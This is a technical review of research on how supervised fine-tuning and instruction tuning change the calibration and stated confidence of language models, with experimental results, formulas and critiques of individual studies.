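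Overshoot shows most clearly in raw confidence. From one epoch to the next, the average log-probability rose for 51 to 68 percent of test outputs, depending on the model and dataset. On SQuAD and GSM8K, most of the outputs that gained confidence did not improve. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, 51 percent of answers became more confident and worse between the first epoch and the end of training, while only 12 percent became less confident and better. On translation, by contrast, 80 percent of Flan-T5's outputs improved while their confidence fell.

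This may be partly because SFT raises the probability of anything that resembles the training answers. On SQuAD and GSM8K, outputs closer to the training data tended to have higher confidence, though the association was small but statistically significant. Resemblance to the training data is some guide to correctness when the test questions are similar to the training questions, but a poor one otherwise.

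## Broad instruction tuning: measured loss of calibration and its explanations

SFT on a single task benefits from test questions that resemble the training questions. Broad instruction tuning mostly lacks this advantage, because its demonstrations are emails, summaries, code and advice, while the usual calibration tests are multiple-choice exams. On these exams, instruct models are nearly always more confident than their base models, without a matching gain in accuracy. SFT's contribution is harder to establish, because most published comparisons use models that also went through preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

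### Supervised training on its own

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues avoided that problem by doing their own fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta. They used two instruction datasets, cut to the same size, and trained for three passes over each. Alpaca is a synthetic set of 52,000 instructions with answers, which GPT-3 generated from 175 tasks written by people. Thousands of volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, which has about 11,000 single-turn English exchanges. The researchers tested the models on predicting a token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

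Updating all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Accuracy stayed roughly level, so the harm came mainly from changes in confidence. OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU it improved calibration after one pass, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the test's instructions, but calibration then deteriorated quickly. Almost every run became less calibrated with more passes, which fits the overshoot that repeated training on the same labels can cause.

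LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper way to fine-tune, was gentler on calibration. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

LoRA training changes only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. Their width is the rank $r$, which was 8 in these runs, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ECE was lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on all three tests, and extra passes often raised it by only about 0.001. On MMLU, even training on Alpaca improved calibration after the first pass.

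Zhu and colleagues see LoRA as a form of regularization that may limit forgetting. LoRA may also preserve calibration simply because the model learns less from the demonstrations in three passes. Their comparison does not rule this out, because they matched the number of passes and not how closely each model fit the demonstrations. Comparing the two methods at equal training loss would help to settle this.

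They also trained one Alpaca model further with RLHF and saw no significant further change in ECE. This stage also used LoRA, so the result is weak evidence that full-scale RLHF does not harm calibration.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on Alpaca and on two far larger and broader collections, the Tulu 3 mixture and OpenHermes, and again found that SFT significantly worsened calibration. With the ordinary SFT loss, Llama 3 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 on Tulu 3 and 0.038 on OpenHermes. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B were 0.134, 0.096 and 0.071. Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of about 0.35 with each dataset.

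*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a multilingual follow-up by members of the same group. It tests models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and includes scores for the base models. The table gives accuracy and ECE averaged over the languages.

| Model | Base model | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 |
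|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 44.0%, 0.073 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 39.1%, 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 35.9%, 0.185 |

ECE rose in all six runs, even though accuracy rose too. Because no later training stage is involved, these runs are the cleanest evidence that broad SFT can damage a base model's calibration. The damage was slight for Mistral and severe for Gemma. Calibration also worsened in languages absent from the tuning data. On the Yoruba questions, confidence rose but accuracy did not change.

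The same study reports an apparent exception on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam with up to ten options in 29 languages. SFT lowered Mistral's ECE there from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu 3. This exception is weak evidence until someone explains an inconsistency in the figures reported for the exam. The Llama base model had an average entropy of 0.391 and an accuracy of 0.19. A distribution with entropy $H$ gives its top option a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, or $2^{-H}$ if the entropy is in bits, so the model's mean confidence was at least 0.68. The ECE of its chosen options should therefore be at least 0.49, the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the reported value is 0.143.

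### Public base and instruct models

Comparisons of public models cover newer and larger systems, at the price of mixing in whatever else the developers did. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They gave each instruct model the plain prompt they used for the base model, and then the same question in the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. These are the averages over the six pairs:

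| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruct, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruct, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Changing the weights added 0.131 to ECE, and the template added another 0.027. The Brier score also rose, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

Individual models differed very widely from the averages. With the plain prompt, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma instruct model got 57 percent of the questions right with a mean confidence of about 0.95. The two base models were almost equally well calibrated, so the gap must come from the models' size or their post-training. All six instruct models also went through later stages such as preference optimization, reinforcement learning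 or distillation, so it is impossible to tell from this design how much of the harm SFT caused.

The template can matter much more when questions have no answer options. *The Alignment Paradox* counted the wrong answers given with at least 0.95 confidence on 22,267 factual questions.

| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
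| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

*The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase to the weights, but its counts don't support this. With the plain prompt, the new weights produced 51 percent of the total increase for Mistral, 34 percent for Qwen and 15 percent for Llama. The rest appeared only with the template.

### Confidence in one's own answers

The template also marks who gave an answer, which directly affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. They then prompted for confidence in that answer, and repeated this for every option.

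Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. The average difference was 0.158 for the probability of "true", 0.181 for a stated percentage and 0.268 for words on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect.

Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average totals ranged from 198 to 315 percent when the answers were in the assistant's turn and from 135 to 243 percent when they were in the user's, depending on the measure. The bias also appeared on open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.098 to 0.261, so it is a simple way to get a more useful confidence.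 In some comparisons, however, the prompt for a percentage also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so position was not the only difference.

The experiment did not identify which training stage creates the bias. SFT is a plausible source, because every demonstration appears in the assistant's turn and the model is trained to reproduce all of them. The model could therefore learn that text in the assistant's turn is usually right. Running the same comparison on the SFT checkpoint of an open model family such as Tulu 3 would test this idea.

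### Stated confidence can improve while option confidence gets worse

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared option confidence with stated confidence in public versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen and Llama instruct models were also trained with preference optimization. On three multiple-choice exams, the ECE of option confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and exam, from an average of 4.9 to 13.2 percentage points. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine.

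Base models' stated confidence was often far below their accuracy, so raising it could improve calibration. On ARC-Easy, a school science exam, the Llama base model answered 82.2 percent of the questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 49.2 percent. The instruct model had the same accuracy but an average stated confidence of 90.4 percent, which reduced the ECE from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, stated confidence rose by a similar amount, from 48.2 to 91.8 percent, but accuracy rose only from 64.1 to 68.4 percent. The instruct model was therefore overconfident on MMLU, and the ECE increased from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

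In all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the instruct model had a worse ECE for stated confidence, whether expressed in percentages or words. Proskurina and colleagues probably got a more mixed result because they asked for confidence only in the option the model had chosen, which was right 57 to 85 percent of the time, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. If a model becomes more confident in every option, its calibration can improve on the options it chooses and worsen on the rest.

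### Does the harm always appear?

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared public base and instruct models from six families, so their results again include the effects of later training stages. They first computed confidence from the summed log-probability of each option's full text. By this measure, ECE was lower for the instruct version in a few cases. These included OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU.

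ECE as they used it considers only the option a model picks. Static calibration error (SCE) also counts the probabilities of the rejected options. It sorts the probabilities of each option $k$ into bins $B_{mk}$ and averages over the $K$ options:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{mk}|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_{mk}) - \text{conf}(B_{mk})\,\bigr|.$$

On the same combinations of model and task, SCE rose or hardly changed. The favourable verdict had depended on ignoring the rejected options.

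Oh and Hwang then measured confidence in two other ways. Exam options often share most of their text, such as four masses that differ only in an exponent, and the shared tokens can outweigh the ones that differ. When they used only the least likely token of each option, SCE fell for Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on two tasks each, by 1 to 6 percent. When they used the option's letter, SCE rose for every model on every task. They conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under strict conditions.

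That conclusion is fair for option letters, but it relies on one of several reasonable measures, chosen after the results showed that the others disagree. A firmer result is that the models' order barely depended on the task. Of the seven pairs they ranked, OLMo-7B always had the largest relative increase in SCE and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Like the spread from Llama to Gemma, this suggests that the details of a developer's training matter a great deal.

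### Narrow data and lost diversity

Zhu and colleagues attribute Alpaca's greater harm to calibration, compared with OpenAssistant's, to its homogeneity. When they mapped the meanings of the answers with a sentence-embedding model, Alpaca's answers formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They admit that the link between homogeneity and calibration rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and one comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from that of homogeneity.

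Synthetic data alone probably doesn't explain the loss of calibration in the 2025 experiments. OpenHermes is also synthetic, yet it gave the lowest ECE on MMLU for two of the three models. Differences in breadth could still explain the results, but OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are also much larger than Alpaca. Higher accuracy explains only part of their better calibration. Mistral's accuracy was 2.3 points higher with OpenHermes than with Alpaca, while its ECE was 6.3 points lower. On GlobalMMLU, Gemma 2 2B was much worse calibrated with OpenHermes than with Tulu 3, so no dataset is best for every model.

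Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that diversity matters. The diversity in question is that of a model's internal features, the numbers from which it computes its output. They borrow a bound that other researchers proved in 2024 for vision-language models. Simplified, it reads

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma})} + \Delta + \varepsilon_N.$$

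Here $E$ is the mean squared distance between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal calibrated model, measured on either new kinds of data or the training data. There are $d$ features, and $\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma})$ is the smallest singular value of their correlation matrix. The term $\Delta$ is the error of the best single model for both kinds of data, and $\varepsilon_N$ generally shrinks as the training set grows.

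For two features with correlation $\rho$, the smallest singular value is $1 - |\rho|$, so the diversity term is 2 if the features are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9. If fine-tuning makes features duplicate one another, as earlier studies found, the bound allows more miscalibration on unfamiliar data.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The output must be a sum of functions that each take one feature, every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and each feature must have the same distribution in training and testing. The last assumption fits poorly with an argument about moving from chat data to exams, because it allows the relations between features to change but not the distribution of any single feature.

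The bound is also too loose to explain any measured loss. The smallest singular value of a correlation matrix is at most 1, so the diversity term is at least $d$, which is in the thousands for these models. The squared distance between two probability distributions never exceeds 2. The inequality therefore holds for every model, however badly calibrated. Lost feature diversity may still be a cause, but showing this would require measuring features and calibration together.

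Diversity in the generated text is easier to measure than diversity in features. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each question and found them more alike after instruction tuning in all nine combinations. But for Qwen on ARC-Easy, stated confidence became better calibrated as the explanations became more alike. This result does not support a general link between diversity and calibration, though it does not refute the argument about features either, since diverse features can produce similar texts.

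### Preference for a format and uncertainty about the answer

A more testable explanation starts from the fact that a model must choose both what to answer and how to put it. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, write the probability of a response $y$ with format $F$ as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, F)\,\pi_\theta(F \mid x).$$

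Suppose a base model gives the letters A to D the probabilities 0.28, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. The other 0.60 goes to responses that begin differently, for instance with an explanation. The model's raw confidence in A is 0.28, but among responses that begin with a letter, the probability of A is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. If A is right 70 percent of the time in such cases, the model is well calibrated about the answer, and its raw confidence is low only because most of the probability goes to responses in other formats.

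He et al. found this pattern in Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models put little probability on the answer letters and looked underconfident. With five examples, they used the letters and were well calibrated. Instruct models used the letters readily but were overconfident with or without examples. In tests of successive training stages, both SFT and preference training raised confidence, whether or not accuracy improved.

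Ideally, instruction tuning would raise $\pi_\theta(F \mid x)$ without changing the model's uncertainty about the answer. He et al. tried to do this with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates, using answers such as "(A)". One run computed the loss only on the opening bracket, another only on the letter, and a third on both. They then tested the models on MMLU without worked examples.

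Training on the bracket alone gave accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model with five examples. Both runs that trained on the letter produced overconfident models. This evidence is unusually direct because the runs differed only in which tokens were included in the loss. However, training on either token also shifted the probability of the other, so format and content were not fully separated. This separation is also hard to extend to ordinary demonstrations, where no single token divides the two.

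He et al. attribute this overconfidence to the labels, because each demonstration gives one answer a probability of 1. But with a proper loss, such labels make a model certain only if it can predict or memorize them.

A mismatch between training and test tasks is a likely missing step in the explanation. A model that is rightly confident about duplicates may carry that confidence over to an exam on which it is wrong far more often. The Yoruba result fits this explanation, since confidence rose on questions about which the SFT data had taught the model nothing. This remains an inference, because none of these studies gradually varied how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks.

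### Why supervised fine-tuning helps in some experiments

The studies in which SFT repaired calibration started with post-trained models rather than base models. The six base models of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.062, while the post-trained Qwen model of Xie and colleagues started at 0.163, which left far more room for improvement.

The starting point is probably not the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues tested their models on the tasks used in training, and Yaldiz and colleagues tested theirs on the training tasks and closely related ones. Instruction data, by contrast, contain few exam questions and few labels that would correct the model's confidence in an answer option.

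A good experiment would separate the effects of the starting model and the training data by giving a base model and an overconfident post-trained model the same two courses of SFT, one on broad data and one on data matched to the benchmark. Existing experiments mostly train calibrated base models on broad data and overconfident models on matched data. Zhu and colleagues' first-pass improvement on MMLU suggests that broad data can help a base model that has not yet learned to handle the benchmark, at least until repeated passes undo the gain.

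Instruction tuning can appear to improve or worsen calibration depending on the measure, even for a single pair of models. On CommonsenseQA, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B was slightly less accurate than the base version, at 82.5 versus 85.2 percent. From base to instruct, ECE rose from 1.6 to 12.7 points for option confidence but fell from 59.1 to 47.0 for stated confidence. In models that reason at length, calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT on a teacher's solutions makes right and wrong solutions follow similar patterns, so their confidences overlap once the reasoning is complete.

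## Copying the confident wording of demonstrations

SFT trains a model to imitate the wording of its demonstrations, including how confident they sound. The people who write demonstrations usually know the answer or have looked it up, so they rarely hedge. The same applies to a teacher model that is given the solution before it writes. A model trained on these answers learns to answer without hedging, even on questions it can't answer correctly.

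### One demonstration, two models

Take the question "What was the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo?" and the demonstration "The film is called Solo." Two models train on it. Both would open with a plain statement 60 percent of the time and with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be", the other 40 percent. After the plain opening, the larger model gives "Solo" a probability of 0.90 and the smaller one gives it 0.05. The loss has a part for the form and a part for the answer:

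$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{plain form} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{Solo} \mid x, \text{plain form}).$$

The form adds 0.51 to each model's loss and pushes both equally towards the plain opening. The answer adds 0.11 for the larger model and 3.00 for the smaller one. The smaller model's low probability for the answer therefore raises its loss but does not affect which wording the loss favours.

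Learning the plain form helps a model match nearly every demonstration in the dataset, while learning the title "Solo" doesn't help with other questions. After enough training, both models answer almost everything plainly. Suppose the larger model is right on 85 percent of new questions about films and the smaller one on 20 percent. If readers take a plain statement to mean 95 percent confidence, the overconfidence gap is 0.10 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one, even though both had the same training.

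Cross-entropy is still a proper loss here, but it calibrates the model's prediction of the demonstrators' wording. If the demonstrators hedge on 3 percent of questions of some kind, the model should learn to hedge on 3 percent of them too. Those hedges will help predict the model's own errors only where the same questions are hard for both the demonstrators and the model. The smaller model's uncertainty may still be visible across its samples, which could name many different films, each in confident wording.

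### Where the argument comes from

In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argued that training on demonstrations, also called behavior cloning, miscalibrates models because the demonstrators may know more than the model does. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed the idea in a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

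According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained network to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. A demonstration that gives the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to use facts in the graph if the genre is there, but a demonstration about "Solo" teaches it to answer without the facts if "Solo" is missing. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca-style models, would make things up more often. He suggested including demonstrations that express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake. SFT could then teach a model how to hedge, but he thought it would take reinforcement learning to teach the model when to hedge.

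The same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg laid out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Goldberg limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and considers SFT very effective for tasks such as summarizing a supplied text. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may simply memorize it, which is harmless but not very useful. If the model generalizes instead, it learns to make up answers. Goldberg adds that distillation can cause both this error and its opposite, because a student may also learn to answer "I don't know" when it knows a fact that the teacher lacked.

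Readers commenting on the note raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all the weights should add the missing fact to the model, much as pretraining does. It may, but the smaller model in the example could learn "Solo" perfectly and still use the plain form for the next film. The second objection cited OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, where the SFT versions hallucinated less than both the base models and the RLHF versions. Those results weaken the argument less than they seem to, because they concern tasks in which the answer should come from a supplied text, and Goldberg had already exempted such tasks. Neither Goldberg nor Schulman, as reported, offered an experiment that measured stated confidence before and after SFT.

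### What imitating ChatGPT showed

A month later, an experiment seemed to support the argument. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

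The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone early in training. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of LLaMA's outputs authoritative before imitation training and 99 percent after 20 million tokens of it, compared with 98 percent of ChatGPT's. Other habits, such as using lists where ChatGPT did, took longer. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 50 percent of the time after 20 million tokens and 81 percent after 150 million.

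Factual knowledge did not improve along with the tone. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the score fell from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could mark down a correct answer inside a conversational sentence. Imitation raised the scores to 22 and 27 when Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 short ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test.

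These results support the argument's premise that a model can acquire an assured tone without the knowledge behind it, but they do not measure calibration. The 98 percent comes from open-ended prompts and the score of 15 comes from factual questions, and the study did not compare the tone of right answers with the tone of wrong ones. The starting figure of 57 percent is also hard to interpret because the base models often failed to follow the instruction at all.

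### Hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty

A direct test would keep the questions and answers fixed and vary only how many demonstrations hedge. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) came close by replacing a model's plain answers with hedged versions of the same answers, but they did not vary the amount of hedging.

They started with three instruction-tuned models, Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of OLMo 2, and sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a hard set of factual questions. They measured the confidence of an answer as the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They converted this share into a phrase, ranging from "impossible" through "possible" and "likely" to "certain", and had another model work the phrase into the answer. They then trained the models on the resulting answers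 with ordinary SFT.

Their measure of success is faithfulness. If $C$ is the sampling confidence of an answer and $D$ is the confidence its wording conveys to a reader, the answer scores

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

The score averages $F$ within each of ten bands of $C$ and then across the bands. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and prompting them to hedge raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.71 for Tülu 3 and 0.79 and 0.78 for OLMo 2.

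Wording unrelated to confidence can score above 0.5, the baseline that Eikema and colleagues use. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, but one that said "it is possible" in every answer would score about 0.75. A fairer baseline is the score from randomly reassigning the hedges that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used on PopQA among its answers, which would be roughly 0.64. The model scored 0.78, well above that, so its wording does follow its uncertainty. This carried over to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it scored 0.76 and 0.77, even though it answers TriviaQA questions correctly three times as often as PopQA questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points.

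More than half of this model's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", which produced odd sentences, such as one that named a film's director while nearly ruling out that answer. Faithful wording can also be miscalibrated. As Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, when a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, the wording will still present that answer as certain.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a similar recipe with five levels of confidence and 40 hedged responses to each of 200 questions. It uses SFT rather than DPO because the aim is to convey the model's uncertainty, not to make the model prefer an uncertain tone.

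### Demonstrations that state a number

Demonstrations can also include an explicit confidence statement. Eikema and colleagues credit Lin, Hilton and Evans with being the first to show, in 2022, that GPT-3 could learn to add such a statement to its answers, using training labels based on how often the model was right. Later methods differ mainly in where the labels come from.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, designed their method, CalibSFT, to prepare models for reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. That reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes states, and the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses.

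They sampled 50 solutions to each maths problem from Qwen3-8B and checked the answers. If a share $q$ of the solutions is right, and $z$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence label is

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z.$$

For a problem that the model solves 30 times out of 50, right solutions get a label of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average label is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which equals the success rate, so a model that can't distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones still learns the correct confidence. A model that could distinguish them perfectly should output 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so for that model the labels are not extreme enough.

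Including $z$ improved the AUROC. In a comparison on a smaller training set, labels that weighted success rate and correctness equally gave an AUROC of 79.7 on eight maths tests, compared with 73.3 for success rate alone and 68.1 for correctness alone. These and the other CalibSFT figures here are percentages.

Wrong solutions present a difficulty, since the model needs to see them with low confidence but shouldn't learn to reproduce them. CalibSFT trains confidence on every response, and reasoning and answers only on the right ones. It also averages the loss separately over the two parts of the text. Otherwise a solution of 2,000 tokens would swamp the few tokens that state the confidence. Wang and colleagues varied these choices and tested the results on the maths tests:

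| Reasoning and answer learned from | Confidence learned from | Loss averaged by part | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | All responses | Not applicable | 43.6 | 74.6 | 17.4 |
| All responses | All responses | No | 58.5 | 61.7 | 27.7 |
| All responses | All responses | Yes | 58.5 | 76.7 | 16.9 |
| Right responses | Right responses | Yes | 59.9 | 77.6 | 17.0 |
| Right responses | All responses | Yes | 58.5 | 79.9 | 14.2 |

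Averaging by part made by far the largest difference to calibration. The choice of responses mattered less. Even the run whose confidence training used only correct solutions, and so included no labels below 0.5, had an ECE within 3 points of the best. Training on confidence alone lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

On the maths tests, CalibSFT without any reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 34.4 to 14.2 and raised the AUROC from 71.9 to 79.9. The improvement transferred only partly to eight tests of factual questions, reading and general reasoning, where the ECE fell from 46.9 to 25.5 but the AUROC also fell, from 65.7 to 61.2. Given the model's accuracy on each of those eight tests, stating a confidence of 0.5 every time would have produced a lower average ECE, 17.9.

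Because 61 percent of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for every label from 0.00 to 1.00, which put the average label near 0.5. This gives later reinforcement learning a wide range of numbers to work with, but it also trains the model to state middling confidence by default. That helps explain why the ECE rose from 3.4 to 30.6 on GSM8K, where the model is right 95 percent of the time. Nearly all of that error was underconfidence. The imitation argument predicts this result, because it holds that the model copies how often each number appears in its demonstrations, whatever its success rate on the task.

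The loss of discrimination outside maths may be avoidable. Training on the smaller set of 5,400 responses, half of them correct, gave an AUROC of 67.8 on the same eight tests, slightly above the starting model's. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT also raised the AUROC, to more than 71 with four of the five algorithms tested.

### Confidence read from the hidden state

A label can also come from the model's internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether an answer would be right. They used the activations after the reasoning ends and just before the answer begins. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.015, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions that the probe was not trained on,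 the figures were 0.014 and 0.529.

Xi and colleagues then used the probe to rewrite demonstrations. They sampled 20 reasoning traces per TriviaQA question and replaced every confidence number with the probe's score. In one trace, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gives a confidence of 85. The rewritten trace keeps the wrong answer and its wording but changes the confidence to 66. Another model filtered out traces whose tone didn't match the new number, and the researchers used 10,000 of the rest as SFT data for the Qwen3-14B base model.

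The most informative comparison for the imitation argument is with the same procedure without the rewriting. The table also includes other sources for the label. The last two columns are averages over EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which were not used for training.

| Confidence in the training traces | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further SFT | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
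| The model's own numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of the question's samples that are right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score for the trace | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The new model was almost as overconfident as the original when trained on the old numbers, but not when trained on the probe's numbers. Accuracy barely differed between the two runs. The run with the old numbers also lacked the extra weight that the probe runs put on the final confidence tokens, but removing that weight from the probe run only raised its ECE on the other sets from 0.113 to 0.129. This is strong evidence that stated confidence follows the numbers in the training text.

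Here the gains do transfer, at least to other short factual questions. Both ECE and AUROC improved on the unseen sets. The labels based on measured accuracy did no better than stating 0.5 every time, which would have given an ECE of about 0.22. This is surprising, because measured accuracy estimates the model's true success rate on the training questions more closely than the probe does. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one kind of label with the values from the other. The probe's ranking with the accuracy values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the unseen sets, while the accuracy ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233. Their explanation is that the probe's output depends only on what the model's activations already encode, which a student can learn to recognize in new questions. On this account, the student can only memorize the other influences on measured accuracy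 question by question.

The averaged probe score worked better than a separate score for each trace, whereas in CalibSFT, distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same problem helped. The subject matter may explain the difference. A maths solution often shows where it went wrong, but reasoning that leads to the answer "York" may look much like reasoning that leads to "Glasgow". The probe's AUROC was only 0.65 among answers to the same question.

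Xi and colleagues also compared their method with ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence number. ConfTuner had a better AUROC on the unseen sets (0.815) but a slightly worse ECE (0.125). Some responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. With ConfTuner, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent of these responses, compared with 0.1 percent with the probe's labels, which replace both numbers.

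The method also worked on multiple-choice questions after retraining on MMLU. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the ECE was 0.058, compared with 0.127 for the original model and 0.130 for labels based on measured accuracy. The method worked less well on competition maths problems, where the factual probe still ranked answers usefully but its scores no longer matched the success rates. The probe also failed on misconceptions, where the model picked the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options. It gave these wrong answers an average confidence of 0.67, and a student trained on its scores was also confidently wrong.

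## Training on facts the model does not know

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg predicted that training a model on demonstrations containing facts it does not know would teach it to make up answers. Later experiments largely confirmed that such training makes a model wrong more often. Most of these experiments did not measure confidence, so they do not show whether the training also makes the model overconfident.

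### More wrong answers, confident wrong answers and worse calibration

Papers on this subject often use the word "hallucination" for several different changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with confidence 0.60, and gets 60 right. The table shows three ways fine-tuning could change this model. A wrong answer counts as confident if the model's confidence in it is at least 0.90.

| Change | Confidence after fine-tuning | Wrong answers | Confident wrong answers | ECE |
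|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 on all 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| More wrong answers | 0.50 on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| More confident wrong answers | 0.90 on 50 (45 right), 0.30 on 50 (15 right) | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Worse calibration | 0.75 on all 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each change can happen without the other two. The model with more confident wrong answers is even an improvement, because its confidence now helps identify the errors. In practice the changes may well occur together, but a fall in accuracy alone is not evidence of overconfidence.

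### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

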